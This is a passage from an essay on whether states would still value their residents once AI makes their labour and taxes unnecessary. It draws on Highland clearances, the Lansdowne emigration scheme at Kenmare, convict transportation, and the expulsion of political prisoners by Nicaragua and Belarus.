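| Works at today's wage | $18,000 | $10,000 | +$8,000 |
| Works at a lower wage | $12,000 | $10,000 | +$2,000 |
| Has no income and gets no help | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Lives on a $20,000 transfer | $4,000 | $30,000 | −$26,000 |

The low-paid worker is worth three-quarters less to the treasury than before, but it still gains from keeping her. If she has no income and the state spends nothing on her, the treasury neither gains nor loses if she leaves, so it will not give up anything to keep her and has no reason to pay or force her to go. It gains from her departure only if she lives on government transfers.

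Drago and Laine expect states to cut what they spend on people, partly because a state that paid everyone an income might fall behind rivals that spent the money on AI. Residents would then cost the state less, and many would have good reason to leave. A state that supported its people generously would give them less reason to leave but would save more when they did. Kulveit and colleagues see a further danger in this support, because citizens who live on the government's money need the cooperation of a government that needed theirs when it lived on their taxes.

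The cost might not matter to a very rich state. If AI brought in $500,000 a year for each resident, a government could easily spend $26,000 on each, and a slight preference for having people around would outweigh the saving from their departure. Drago and Laine reply that neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural stopping point, and that tension between states has grown recently, in the richest period in history. Their reply shows that abundance cannot guarantee good treatment, but not that a rich government would drive people away to save a small sum.

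### Who would collect the income from AI

One weakness of the comparison with oil is that an oilfield stays where it is and its owner can sell from it for decades, while an AI developer has to keep spending to stay ahead of competitors developing better or cheaper systems. If competition is strong enough, most of the gains go to customers through lower prices, leaving little profit for the state to tax.

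This would change who benefits from AI, but it would not make human labour valuable again. Drago and Laine expect land, energy, computing power and factories to keep their value whatever happens to individual developers. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits and rare earth deposits, whose supply nobody can increase at will. A government could tax the income from these things heavily without discouraging anyone from producing them.

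Governments might also still gain from keeping the owners of AI systems as residents. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) cites research by Jakobsen and colleagues in which each percentage point of wealth tax reduced the number of very wealthy residents by about 2%. At that rate, a country with 1,000 of them would lose about 20 after introducing a 1% tax. The effect is small, but it shows that some rich people can and do leave.

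How much revenue a government loses when asset owners emigrate depends on what it taxes. It loses consumption taxes and wealth taxes on residents, but it can still tax a data centre or a plot of land whose owner has moved abroad. A government that relies on taxes of the second kind can ignore an owner's threat to emigrate, but it would worry more about companies. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) points out that multinational firms can transfer intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries and record their profits there. The freedom to leave might then protect AI companies better than it protects people.

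Most states do not have leading AI companies to tax. Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, counts 193 countries without a developer at the frontier of AI, and argues that they face greater risks than the United States, where the growing tax base and the voters who can redistribute it are both American. Wossnig simulates a country like Britain that uses foreign AI. In his standard version, about an eighth of national output leaves the country each year as licence fees to foreign owners, who gradually acquire about 70% of the country's capital. If AI companies gain more power to set prices, the fees could reach a quarter of output. These results depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show how a country could lose its taxable wages without gaining taxable profits.

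Such a country would be poorer than a rentier state and would still need whatever its residents could pay. It could try to tax AI where people use it. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage charge on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure and bill for use, with the money going to the customer's country. But they would exempt use by businesses, which pay the licence fees in Wossnig's model. He finds that a tax on digital sales or on payments abroad would be a better way to tax those fees. And if customers pay the token charge out of a state transfer, the state is again getting its own money back.

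### Votes and time

A government may still need votes from people who bring it no money. *We may miss the sweatshops*, an essay in the American online magazine The Argument, predicts that elections will give American politicians strong reasons to share the gains from AI if the country's democratic institutions survive. Leicht notes that people who fear becoming an underclass still have considerable political power, and that their government could tax the leading AI laboratories, take them over or restrict automation by law.

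Existing democracies offer some support for this view. British politicians want pensioners' votes, although the average pensioner costs the state far more than she pays in tax. But pensioners live among workers who fund their pensions and expect to draw pensions themselves. No democracy has had an electorate in which almost nobody helps fund the state.

Drago and Laine agree that democracy offers the best protection. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. They worry that few countries have institutions as good as Norway's were when it found oil. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that elections alone would be enough, because politicians might come to depend on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and even on what existing laws mean. A government would also lose less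 by withdrawing rights from people whose work and taxes it did not need.

Revolt is a weaker safeguard on this account. Drago and Laine cite research by Eibl and Hertog which suggests that fear of uprisings led several Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. They answer that a regime can withdraw such concessions once the danger has passed, and that surveillance and armed drones could prevent its return. This answer depends on AI replacing soldiers and police, and would fail if AI replaced office workers long before it replaced infantry.

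People may also have more time than these arguments suggest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to become much more capable and to transform society, but at a speed that depends mainly on how fast people and organisations can adapt. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials would still take years. Leicht adds that economists disagree about whether AI will replace workers or move them into other jobs. If adaptation is slow, or if workers move into other jobs, most residents could spend a long period yielding somewhat less revenue than before while still having wages, votes and places in the army and civil service.

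Firms and workers might act before the machines were ready, though. Kulveit and colleagues expect both to invest less in skills for work they think AI will soon do, which would make the switch to AI more likely. Slow adoption also wouldn't change the incentives that exist once adoption is complete, but it could give people time to use their remaining influence to secure lasting rights or property.

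### Immigration without a demand for labour

A resident's threat to leave also depends on whether another country will take her. The Argument's essay says that for a generation or more, Americans who wanted a liberal immigration policy have argued mainly that immigrants' work makes the country richer. If machines did the work, that reason would disappear. Immigrants would instead need support, which would take money from voters and give it to people who cannot vote. The essay predicts that demands for tighter borders will grow just as poor countries lose the export industries, such as clothing, through which others escaped poverty.

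The effect would be uneven. According to the essay, rich countries might still want particular highly skilled immigrants, and perhaps care workers if too few citizens took those jobs. At first, even a limited loss of office work could close some borders, because unemployed office workers would compete for the manual jobs that immigrants now do.

In the game between citizen and government, AI would lower both L, the value a government places on keeping a resident, and E, the value to her of leaving, though not necessarily at the same speed. A country that imports its AI might still need its residents' taxes after richer countries had stopped admitting them, and its government could then treat them badly without fearing that they would leave. In a country with large AI revenues, residents might have little reason to leave as long as government transfers continued. If the transfers stopped,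 they would want to leave, but by then perhaps no country would admit them.

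## Scottish and Irish landlords who paid their tenants to leave

In 1803, the owners of large estates in the Scottish Highlands wanted Parliament to make emigration harder because they needed their tenants' labour. By the 1820s, that labour had lost most of its value, and they wanted Parliament to help the same people leave. Like a government, these landlords decided who could live on their land and on what terms. In Ireland, the agent of one large estate wrote down what his employer would save by shipping the poorest tenants to America.

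### From soldiers to seaweed

Until the rising of 1745, in which several clans fought to restore the exiled Stuart kings, Highland chiefs needed people partly as soldiers. According to the House of Commons' *Second Report from the Select Committee on Emigration, Scotland*, published in 1841, chiefs had valued their estates by their population and the number of men they could bring into battle. They divided the land into very small holdings to support more families.

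Chiefs also wanted rent, and the two aims could conflict. *Aspects of commerce, community and culture* (McGeachy, 1988) describes how the second Duke of Argyll began letting farms to the highest bidder in 1737. Rents on the islands of Mull and Tiree rose by 60%, but many tenants could not pay them. From 1738 to 1743 the Duke collected an average of £980 a year out of £1,320 due. People were already leaving the county, and 423 from the island of Islay settled in New York between 1737 and 1740. The third Duke, who inherited in 1743 when another rising was expected, lowered some rents, ended the open bidding and had tenants swear allegiance. His concessions don't show whether he needed money or loyal men more, but either need gave him a reason to keep his tenants.

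After the government crushed the rising, chiefs no longer needed private armies, but on the west coast and in the islands kelp gave them a new reason to want people. Families cut seaweed in summer, dried it and burned it to make kelp, an ash that landlords sold to soap and glass makers for its alkali. The price soared during the wars with France, which interrupted supplies of a rival alkali from Spain.

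John Bowie, a lawyer who managed several Highland estates, said in the House of Commons' *First Report from the Select Committee on Emigration, Scotland* that kelp sold for £20 a ton at its peak. By his figures, even at £15 a ton, an estate that produced 1,100 tons a year made a profit of £13,200 on top of its ordinary rents, after spending £3 a ton on making and shipping the kelp. Making kelp was hard work that lasted only a few weeks each summer, but it needed many workers. Landlords therefore let tenants split their crofts (small rented plots) among their married sons and daughters, until some crofts held three or four families.

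Most landlords now fiercely opposed emigration, according to Auer's *Emigration*, and their lobbying produced the Passenger Vessels Act in June 1803. The Act limited the number of passengers according to a ship's size, and required more provisions and, on ships with many passengers, a surgeon. These rules protected passengers, but the limit also left fewer people to share the cost of each crossing. If a voyage cost £1,000 and the ship could take 100 people instead of 250, the fare would have had to rise from £4 to £10, not counting the surgeon's pay.

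In Clark and colleagues' game, a government that depends on a citizen who can leave will give back what it took from her. The Highland landlords depended on their tenants and knew the tenants could leave, but they responded by making it more expensive to go. Bowie remembered the kelp years as comfortable for the tenants, but he spoke for the landlords and had known the estates closely only since about 1829, after the boom ended.

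### When the price fell

Kelp lost its value after the wars, mainly because other sources of alkali became cheaper. From 1822 the government cut and then abolished the duty on salt, from which manufacturers could make alkali. It also lowered the duties on imported alkalis. By about 1840 Bowie was selling kelp for £2 a ton, although it cost £3 to make and ship. A profit of £12 a ton had become a loss of £1, and some landlords kept production going only to give their tenants work.

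The people who had settled there to work on the kelp were still there. On one estate that Bowie knew, 1,108 crofters paid about £5,200 a year in total. He estimated that 8,310 people lived on their crofts, so the rent came to about 12 shillings and 7 pence (£0.63) a head. When crops failed in 1836 and 1837, Bowie sent more than £2,000 worth of food to the estates in his charge, while their owner was receiving very little rent.

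Bowie wanted to replace the smallest crofts with larger farms for sheep and cattle. When a member of the committee asked whether this would return the land to its wild state, Bowie answered that the great advantage was "to get quit of the people". A landlord could want a crofter to leave even if she paid her rent every year, because he expected to earn more from the land without her.

Some landlords tried to stop new households from forming. On estates that Bowie managed, a young man who married without land of his own had to leave with his wife. Bowie once had a house pulled down because a father had secretly built it for his married son. Many landlords went further and evicted whole communities to make room for sheep, in the Highland clearances. In Sutherland, in the far north, landlords moved people from the hills to the coast. Bowie told the committee that this would not work in the western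 islands, where people driven off an estate would often have to be "driven into the sea".

The committee concluded that the western Highlands and islands had between 45,000 and 80,000 more people than they could feed or employ, and that famine was bound to return. It recommended emigration on a scale possible only with government help. It had heard that Upper Canada alone could take 50,000 people a year, including the families of 10,000 labourers.

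Some of the committee's members thought it had listened to only one side. Edward Ellice wanted it to ask whether evictions and large farms had made the distress worse, and whether better farming could support more people at home. The members split five to five, and the chairman cast the deciding vote against him. A proposal to say that emigration would do no lasting good without a new poor law lost by four votes to one. The committee heard from the governor of the Canada Company, which still had about 1.7 million acres of Upper Canada to sell. The committee's report is therefore good evidence of what landlords wanted, but weaker evidence that the Highlands could not have supported their people.

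Parliament had already helped the landlords in 1827, when it repealed the restrictions of 1803. After several more bad harvests, the Emigration Advances Act of 1851 offered them cheap loans to pay for their tenants' passages. The Highland and Island Emigration Society, founded in 1852, helped landlords who agreed to pay a third of the fare. Auer quotes one landlord who thought it would be "absolute insanity" to miss this chance to get rid of the surplus population.

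Landlords facing similar losses behaved differently. In 1841 Bowie hoped that John Gordon of Cluny, the very rich new owner of the island of Barra, would help its people to emigrate. Gordon did pay for passages to Canada, but Ó Gráda (2018), in *The Next World and the New World*, describes the evictions on Barra in the late 1840s as brutal, violent and deadly. The owners of the Sutherland estate spent £18,000 on relief during the distress of the same decade. They had cleared much of their land a generation earlier, so they had less to gain from evicting people again.

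### The calculation at Kenmare

In Ireland, the law made poor tenants expensive for landlords. The potato crop, on which about a third of the population depended almost entirely, failed in 1845 and much more completely in 1846. In June 1847 Parliament made Irish ratepayers, who paid a local property tax, cover the whole cost of relieving the poor. The burden was heaviest in the districts with the most hunger, and landlords there paid much of it.

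The Marquess of Lansdowne, a British cabinet minister, owned a mountainous estate around Kenmare, in County Kerry. About 12,800 people lived on it before the famine, and at least 1,000 of them had died by the end of 1849. In 1850 he hired a new agent, William Steuart Trench, who believed Malthus's theory that population outgrows its food supply. Trench thought emigration was the only way to save the estate from bankruptcy, according to The Irish Times' *The diaspora in microcosm*.

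That November, Trench travelled to Lansdowne's mansion in England to present a calculation he later published in his memoirs. About 3,000 paupers from the estate were living on relief, and each would cost at least £5 a year in the workhouse, which housed and fed the destitute. The total was £15,000 a year. The whole estate had a taxable value of barely £10,000 a year, so the poor rate would have to reach 150% of that value. Lansdowne had to pay the rate before he could keep any rent, so he could expect no income from the estate for years. Trench told him the cost would continue "unless these people died or left".

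Passage to America for all 3,000, with a little money for clothes and a few shillings each on landing, would take a single payment of between £13,000 and £14,000, or about £4.50 a head. Lansdowne would recover this in eleven months. In the game, L was about −£5 a year for each pauper, so he gained by paying for the ticket even if the pauper would otherwise have stayed in the workhouse for only one year.

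Trench's calculation had two weaknesses. Public grants had so far helped to pay for the workhouse, so part of the saving was on costs that Lansdowne had not yet had to pay. Trench also generally required applicants to enter the workhouse before he would pay their fare, so the offer itself drew people in, and some of those he sent away might never have cost the estate £5 a year.

Lansdowne accepted the plan at once and gave Trench £8,000 to begin. Trench selected about 200 people a week, and an employee walked them some sixty miles to the port of Cork. *From Famine to Five Points* (Anbinder, 2002) reports from the estate's records that about 3,000 had left by the end of 1851, at a cost of £9,500. Others followed, and *William Steuart Trench* (The Irish Times, 2022) puts the total at some 4,500. By 1853 the workhouse held 14 paupers from two of the estate's parishes, down from 2,500.

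### Who went and how they fared

Emigrants who pay their own way are usually young adults who can work. Lansdowne paid for whole families, including people few relatives abroad would have sent for first. Anbinder compared the passengers on one ship, probably all from the estate, with a sample of other Irish people who reached New York in the same months of 1851.

| Age | Lansdowne's emigrants | Other Irish arrivals |
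|---|---|---|
| 16 or younger | 43% | 22% |
| 17 to 35 | 37% | 74% |
| 36 or older | 20% | 4% |

The £9,500 came to about £3 a head, a third less than Trench had estimated, and the emigrants went short of supplies as a result. Of the first 1,700, who sailed to New York, at most 226 received clothing and 1,350 received no food for the voyage. They lived on the ship's ration, which was a pound of bread or meal and less than a pint of water a day. Lord Palmerston, another cabinet minister with Irish estates, had given his emigrants extra flour, biscuit, meat, sugar and tea. Trench admitted privately that proper supplies "would have cost thousands more".

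New Yorkers found some of the emigrants starving in the streets, and the city's two leading newspapers blamed Lansdowne by name. When Irish papers reprinted the stories in April 1851, Trench raised his spending on supplies more than twentyfold, from about 9 pence a person to about 17 shillings. Bad publicity, rather than the emigrants' poverty, led Trench to treat later groups better. But he had also stopped letting them choose their port, and sent them all to Quebec.

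Many of the early arrivals died in a New York hospital ward that people called the Lansdowne Ward. Hundreds of others settled in Five Points, the city's most notorious slum. The men worked mostly as labourers and the women as servants and washerwomen. Yet Anbinder estimates that by mid-1855 about half of the Lansdowne families in the district had opened an account at the Emigrant Savings Bank, with a median first deposit of $100. Ellen Holland, who had probably spent two years in the Kenmare workhouse with her three sons, deposited $110 in 1853. Her husband and eldest son were dead by July 1855, but by 1860 she had $201.20.

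Ó Gráda puts the Lansdowne savers' median first deposit at $99, about three months' wages, compared with $60 for all Irish customers of the bank. The records leave out those who died and those who never had anything to deposit, so they overstate how well the group did. The savers' progress was also limited. Of the Lansdowne savers he could trace who had first lived in the ward that included Five Points, 88% were still there in 1860, compared with 67% of other Irish savers. Even so, many of the tenants had better lives after their landlord paid to be rid of them than they had on his estate.

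### How free the choice was

Trench insisted that he had evicted nobody to make them emigrate and had not put "the slightest pressure" on anyone. Only about fifty of the estate's paupers turned down the offer. He wrote that the rest rushed to leave because they feared the money would run out. His critics included John O'Sullivan, the Catholic archdeacon of Kenmare, who called the scheme an "ill-advised extermination", using the word in its older sense of driving people out. But O'Sullivan acknowledged that Lansdowne charged reasonable rents and did not evict tenants who were years behind on payments.

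Trench did not need to threaten anyone, because the alternative to leaving was already terrible. In April 1849 the Kenmare workhouse held 1,800 people in a building meant for 500. O'Sullivan reported that the women sat for months on a bare clay floor, without shoes or stools. Disease killed hundreds of inmates during the famine. The law of 1847 also required families to give up all but a quarter of an acre before they could receive relief, so many paupers had no farm to return to. Trench had not made that law or caused the blight, but both made his offer more attractive.

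People with more money were leaving too, which suggests that the wish to go was real. O'Sullivan wrote in 1849 that the better-off farmers and labourers were fleeing to America as if from a plague. The paupers probably chose freely, in that the offer was better than what they had and nobody forced them to take it, but they could not have stayed and lived decently.

The tenants were also in no position to bargain. Each pauper who refused to leave would have cost Lansdowne £5 a year, so he could have spent several pounds more on food and clothing for the voyage and still saved money. But a starving family could not hold out for better terms when others were waiting to take its place on the ship.

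### Why more landlords did not pay

Ó Gráda cites an estimate that Irish landlords helped only about 22,000 people emigrate between 1846 and 1850, while roughly a million left Ireland during the famine and its immediate aftermath. Many landlords were too deeply in debt to pay the fares, even if the savings would have covered the expense within a year. In Donegal, Mayo and Connemara, where hunger was among the worst, no landlord ran a large scheme. Landlords could also evict people without paying their fares, and many did. Local officials had spent about £11,000 sending 2,592 workhouse inmates abroad by March 1851, but the government in London refused to finance emigration on a large scale.

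Money does not fully explain Lansdowne's timing either. He was already paying for most of his tenants' relief at the end of 1847, yet he waited three more years before paying them to leave. Anbinder suggests that he may have hoped they would survive the blight without such a large expense. Highland landlords wanted income from sheep, but they also feared another famine. The 1841 committee believed that thousands would have died in 1836 and 1837 without about £70,000 in aid from the government and the public, and Bowie dreaded having to appeal for such aid again. He knew of no compulsory poor rate in the distressed districts, so landlords who sent food there did so without a tax law requiring it.

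Landlords also lacked a state's power over who could leave the country or stay in it. Highland landlords needed Parliament to restrict emigration in 1803 and to remove the restrictions in 1827. A landlord could evict a family from his estate but not expel it from the country, and if the family stayed nearby, he might still have to help support it through the poor rate.

Lansdowne could send his tenants away mainly because another country would take them. More than 250,000 immigrants landed in New York in 1851, and the city let in even those who arrived in rags. Other places were less willing. In 1852 Boston sent many destitute people from the Lansdowne estate back to New York, where they had first landed. British towns used their settlement laws to return more than 67,000 paupers to Ireland between 1847 and 1853. The Australian colonies were short of both servants and wives, but colonists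 had to pay for a scheme that brought them more than 4,000 orphan girls from Irish workhouses. They forced the government to end it in 1850.

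## Banishment, from convict ships to Nicaragua and Belarus

Unlike the Highland and Irish landlords, a state can expel people from the country. Between 1718 and 1868 Britain shipped more than 200,000 convicts overseas, most of them thieves. More recently, Nicaragua and Belarus have expelled political prisoners. In each case the government wanted to be rid of people enough to use force.

### Convicts whom planters wanted

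The Transportation Act of 1718 let English judges send ordinary thieves to America for seven years. Criminals whom the Crown had spared from execution usually went for fourteen years, and anyone who came back early could be hanged. About 50,000 convicts from Britain and Ireland had crossed the Atlantic by 1775, when the American war stopped the ships.

Transporting convicts cost the British government very little. It paid merchants a few pounds to take each convict from London and the nearby counties. The merchants made their profit in Virginia and Maryland, where field hands were scarce and planters would buy a convict's labour for the length of the sentence. A planter typically paid £10 to £15 for a man, perhaps a third of the price of an enslaved African. By 1772 the trade was profitable enough for the Treasury to stop its subsidy.

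Colonists who bought no convicts had less reason to like the convict trade. Virginia tried to obstruct it by law, but the Crown struck the law down, and in 1751 Benjamin Franklin proposed sending rattlesnakes to England in return for the convicts. Independence gave Americans the power to refuse them. In 1784 the convict ship Mercury could not land its passengers in the United States, while Britain's prisons and hulks (old ships moored as floating jails) were filling up.

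Britain founded New South Wales in 1788 largely to have another place to send convicts. About 162,000 convicts went to Australia over the next eighty years. Transporting them was expensive at first. By 1797 the government had spent roughly £1 million on the colony and sent some 6,000 convicts there, or about £170 for each. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wanted a contract to run a prison of his own design, had offered to keep prisoners for £12 a year each. At that price, £170 would have paid for about fourteen years in his prison. Bentham was not a neutral judge, and nobody tested his price because the government did not build the prison.

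The cost per head fell as free settlers arrived, because officials could assign convicts to private employers, who fed and clothed them in return for their work. In 1838 a parliamentary committee put the whole cost since the colony's founding at about £8 million, or £80 a convict. At Bentham's price, £80 would have paid for less than seven years in prison, and the usual minimum sentence was seven. Few convicts could afford the voyage home, so Britain also seldom had to deal with them again.

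### The colonies refuse

By the 1830s New South Wales had many free workers, who thought convict labour held down their wages. Other colonists disliked living in a place known for its criminals. Britain stopped sending convicts there in 1840 and sent more to Van Diemen's Land, now Tasmania, which soon had more convicts than its employers could use.

The British government then looked for other colonies to share the convicts. In September 1849 the Neptune reached the Cape Colony, in southern Africa, with nearly 300 convicts. Colonists pledged not to deal with anyone who helped to land or employ them, and merchants refused to sell food to the government and its garrison. The governor kept the convicts on the ship for five months, and in February 1850 it sailed on to Van Diemen's Land. In the months before the Neptune reached the Cape, Melbourne had turned away one convict ship, and a crowd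 in Sydney had demonstrated against another, the Hashemy. The Hashemy's convicts landed anyway, and many quickly found employers.

Opponents across the Australian colonies formed a league against transportation in 1851. Prospectors found gold there a few months later, and free people began paying their own passage while Britain was still sending convicts at public expense. The last convict ship to Van Diemen's Land arrived in 1853. Western Australia, desperate for labour, had asked for convicts and received nearly 10,000 between 1850 and 1868, despite protests from the eastern colonies.

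Transportation ended partly because colonies refused to take convicts, but also because Britain had built new prisons and reformers had long doubted that transportation deterred anybody. The Cape's boycott, however, worked on its own, before the gold rush and against a government that still wanted to send convicts. It succeeded because the colonists could make landing the convicts more trouble than it was worth.

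### Taking away nationality

A transported convict remained a British subject and could legally come home after serving the sentence. The Soviet Union took away its exiles' right to return by withdrawing their nationality. It did this in 1921 to a great many people who had fled the revolution, and from the 1960s it used the same power against individual critics. In February 1974 police arrested the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, and the next day the authorities stripped him of his citizenship and flew him to West Germany. The cellist Mstislav Rostropovich lost his citizenship in 1978 while living abroad. The government kept Andrei Sakharov in the country because he had helped to design its hydrogen bomb and knew too much to be let out. In 1980 it confined him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners.

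By then international law discouraged the practice. Article 15 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right to a nationality and forbids states to take it away arbitrarily. Under the 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness, a member state may not withdraw a person's nationality if that would leave them with none. The main exceptions cover people who obtained their nationality by fraud and naturalised citizens who have lived abroad for years. A state can also keep the power to denationalise someone who has seriously harmed its vital interests, but only if its law already contained that power when it joined and it declared so at the time. The person must have a fair hearing. The convention's Article 9 forbids removing anyone's nationality on political grounds.

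These rules protect other states as well as individuals. A country can normally send unwanted foreigners home, because their own state has to admit them. If that state has expelled them and cancelled their papers, the country they arrive in can't return them and can't easily send them elsewhere. After the Soviet decree of 1921, the League of Nations had to create a travel document, the Nansen passport, for people in this position.

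### Nicaragua gives its prisoners away

Nicaragua joined the 1961 convention in 2013. In 2018 Daniel Ortega's government crushed nationwide protests, killing hundreds of people, and in 2021 it jailed his leading potential challengers. On 9 February 2023 it put 222 political prisoners on a plane to Washington. Many learned where they were going only at the airport.

A court in Managua had ordered the prisoners' deportation as traitors. The constitution did not allow the state to take away a Nicaraguan's nationality for treason, so on the same day the National Assembly passed a law permitting it and voted to amend the constitution. The amendment needed a second vote in the following year's session, so the prisoners lost their nationality before the constitution allowed it.

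Six days later a court did the same to 94 other people, including the novelists Sergio Ramírez and Gioconda Belli. Most of them were already abroad. The court declared them fugitives and ordered their property seized, and the government stopped paying some of them their pensions. In Clark and colleagues' game, when a citizen leaves, the government keeps what it has already taken. In Nicaragua that could be a house or a lifetime's pension contributions.

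One prisoner, Rolando Álvarez, the Catholic bishop of Matagalpa, had refused to board the plane. The next day a court sentenced him to more than 26 years in prison and stripped him of his nationality. The government held him for eleven more months, then sent him to Rome in January 2024 with eighteen other churchmen. In September 2024 it flew another 135 prisoners to Guatemala. Days later it took their nationality and assets (The Tico Times, 2024).

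With Álvarez, these groups add up to 452 people, the total given by the UN Group of Human Rights Experts on Nicaragua (2025). Only one of them was still in the country. The total leaves out people who lost their nationality without a court order and people denied new passports by consulates. The government has also stopped people at the border. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Nicaragua 2025* cites 318 entry bans that the UN group documented between 2018 and 2025. UN News (2026) reported that by March 2026, refusals to issue documents had left thousands more people in exile.

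Other governments softened the effect. Spain offered citizenship to the 222 and then to the 94, and Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Mexico offered nationality or residence. The United States let the 222 stay for two years while they sought something permanent. Guatemala took in the 135 temporarily so that they could apply to settle elsewhere. These offers gave people a legal identity but did not restore their Nicaraguan nationality, and accepting a new passport may count against them, since Nicaragua has restricted dual nationality. Its new constitution also allows the authorities to denationalise people for "treason", which Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Nicaragua* (2026) describes as domestic legal cover for what the government had been doing since 2023.

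Ortega said in 2023 that he had asked the United States for nothing in return, and American officials also described the release as Nicaragua's own decision. He may have hoped for some goodwill, but a government that hands over 222 prisoners without demanding anything must see some advantage in their absence, if only an end to complaints about their treatment in jail.

### Belarus trades its prisoners

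Alexander Lukashenko has ruled Belarus since 1994. Hundreds of thousands of people protested after the 2020 presidential election, believing he had rigged it, and police arrested more than 65,000 people. Western governments imposed sanctions, and from 2025 Lukashenko bargained with the United States to have them lifted, mainly by offering to release prisoners. The UN Group of Independent Experts on the Situation of Human Rights in Belarus (2026) counted 192 people whom he released and expelled in 2025, at least 162 of them political prisoners. The table lists the larger releases since September 2025.

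| Date | Released | Where they went | What the United States lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2025 | 52 | 51 to Lithuania; one refused | Sanctions on Belavia, the national airline |
| 13 December 2025 | 123 | 114 to Ukraine, 9 to Lithuania | Sanctions on potash, a fertiliser that Belarus exports |
| 19 March 2026 | 250 | 235 freed inside Belarus, 15 to Lithuania | Sanctions on two state banks, the finance ministry and potash companies |
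| 16 September 2026 | 25 | Lithuania | Sanctions on a paint maker and a timber and paper group |

The December destinations come from the EU's asylum agency, the EUAA, and the March figures from Reuters' *Belarus releases 250 prisoners, US agrees sanctions relief, Vilnius embassy says* (2026). Meduza's *Belarus to free 25 political prisoners in exchange for U.S. lifting sanctions* (2026) names Lakokraska and Bellesbumprom as the two companies in the latest deal. RFE/RL's *Belarus Frees 25 Political Prisoners As US Says It Will Ease Sanctions* (2026) reports that the prisoners arrived in Vilnius.

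Most of the prisoners expelled in 2025 were never asked to agree to exile, although people often describe these as releases on that condition. The UN group interviewed 28 people from the first three releases. State security officers in balaclavas had taken most of them from their cells without explanation, often handcuffed and with bags over their heads, and driven them to woods near the Lithuanian border. One man thought he was being taken to his execution. Most had not asked for a pardon or agreed to leave. They also received no release papers, so they could not tell whether they would have to finish their sentences if they went back.

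For some, this replaced a short remaining sentence with indefinite exile. An adviser to the exiled opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya said in an Associated Press report that about half of the September 2025 group were close to finishing their terms. Her team wanted the Americans to insist that prisoners freed in the future could stay in Belarus.

In March 2026 most of them did stay. Washington still eased its sanctions, so the Americans evidently did not require expulsion. The fifteen people Belarus sent away included three of its best-known human rights defenders, Marfa Rabkova, Valiantsin Stefanovic and Nasta Loika. This choice suggests that the government most wanted to be rid of people who could organise others, though it had been far less selective six months earlier, when it put all 52 on the bus.

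Those who remain are closely watched. According to the EUAA, former political prisoners must stay at home from ten at night until six in the morning and need police permission to leave their district. These restrictions can last up to ten years. People on the state's list of terrorists reportedly cannot have a bank account or a SIM card, and private employers come under pressure not to hire former prisoners. This harassment drives many people out of the country, as expulsion would.

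Belarus has seldom needed to withdraw anyone's nationality formally, because it can leave people legally Belarusian but with no means of proving it. Fourteen of those expelled in September 2025 and eighteen of those sent to Ukraine in December arrived with no identity documents. Eight others left with valid passports and later found them cancelled, according to JURIST's *UN experts warn Belarus political prisoners face continuing repression* (2026). A September 2023 decree had already stopped embassies from renewing passports, which affects an estimated 200,000 to 500,000 Belarusians in exile.

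The trade gives Lukashenko a reason to keep a stock of prisoners, much as East Germany had a reason to hold people whom West Germany would buy. It is harder to establish whether the trade has led him to arrest more people. Belarusian courts convicted at least 1,254 people on political charges in 2025, more than six for every person expelled, but mass arrests had begun years before the deals. ABC News' *Belarus frees 25 prisoners in exchange for the US lifting some sanctions* (2026) reported that the rights group Viasna counted 1,146 political prisoners in February 2026 and 887 in September. More political prisoners have therefore left prison this year than have entered it.

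### The man who got off the bus

Mikola Statkevich, a 69-year-old former army officer who ran against Lukashenko in 2010, was in poor health and serving a fourteen-year sentence when guards put him on the bus to Lithuania on 11 September 2025. At the border he called the journey a "forced deportation", pushed his way out and stayed for several hours in the strip between the two countries. Belarusian police then took him back to prison.

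Lukashenko's spokeswoman later said the president had pardoned Statkevich long before. In Pozirk's *Knight Mikoła*, a Belarusian political analyst asks why, in that case, the police had locked him up again. His family heard almost nothing about him for months. He had a stroke on 21 January 2026, and on 19 February the authorities let him go home to Minsk, where he had trouble speaking.

According to Pozirk, Lukashenko released Statkevich because a death in custody would have damaged the talks with Washington. Lukashenko had said in September that Statkevich would die soon, adding "God forbid, he dies in prison." Officially, Lukashenko acted on the family's request because of Statkevich's condition. Both explanations can be true, but Pozirk's would explain why a sick prisoner had some protection from a government that had no wish to keep him. In September, *Tactical concessions are not a political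 change* (Liubakova, 2026) described him as still in Belarus and able to write posts, with his legal status unknown.

Statkevich refused to leave Belarus and was able to stay, but he spent five more months in a penal colony and lost his health. The bishop of Matagalpa also refused to leave Nicaragua but ended up abroad anyway.

Exiles can occasionally return. Andrzej Poczobut, a journalist from Belarus's Polish minority, went to Poland in a prisoner swap in April 2026, kept his Belarusian passport and has since travelled back. Liubakova, a Belarusian journalist, warns against reading this as reform. She thinks the government found it more useful for the moment to let him in than to arrest him again.

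### Who takes the banished, and why they had to go

A government can banish people only if another country will admit them. Britain lost first America and then the Cape as destinations for its convicts when each refused to accept more. Countries that receive political prisoners face a harder choice than the Cape colonists, who could turn away the Neptune's convicts without feeling responsible for what became of them. If Lithuania refused a busload of Belarusian dissidents, they would go back to their cells. But by admitting them, Lithuania makes it easier for Belarus to expel people. Hirschman saw the same problem in 1970, when he wrote that the Latin American republics' generous practice of asylum could almost pass for a conspiracy to restrain voice.

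A receiving country could admit the people and still impose consequences on the government that expelled them. The UN experts on Nicaragua have urged other states to take it to the International Court of Justice under the 1961 convention, which any member can do. One of those experts, the American lawyer Reed Brody, told Rivas in the interview *Reed Brody* that a ruling against Nicaragua would have a very significant impact. A ruling could not by itself make Ortega restore anybody's nationality, though, and he has already pulled Nicaragua out of the UN Human Rights Council.

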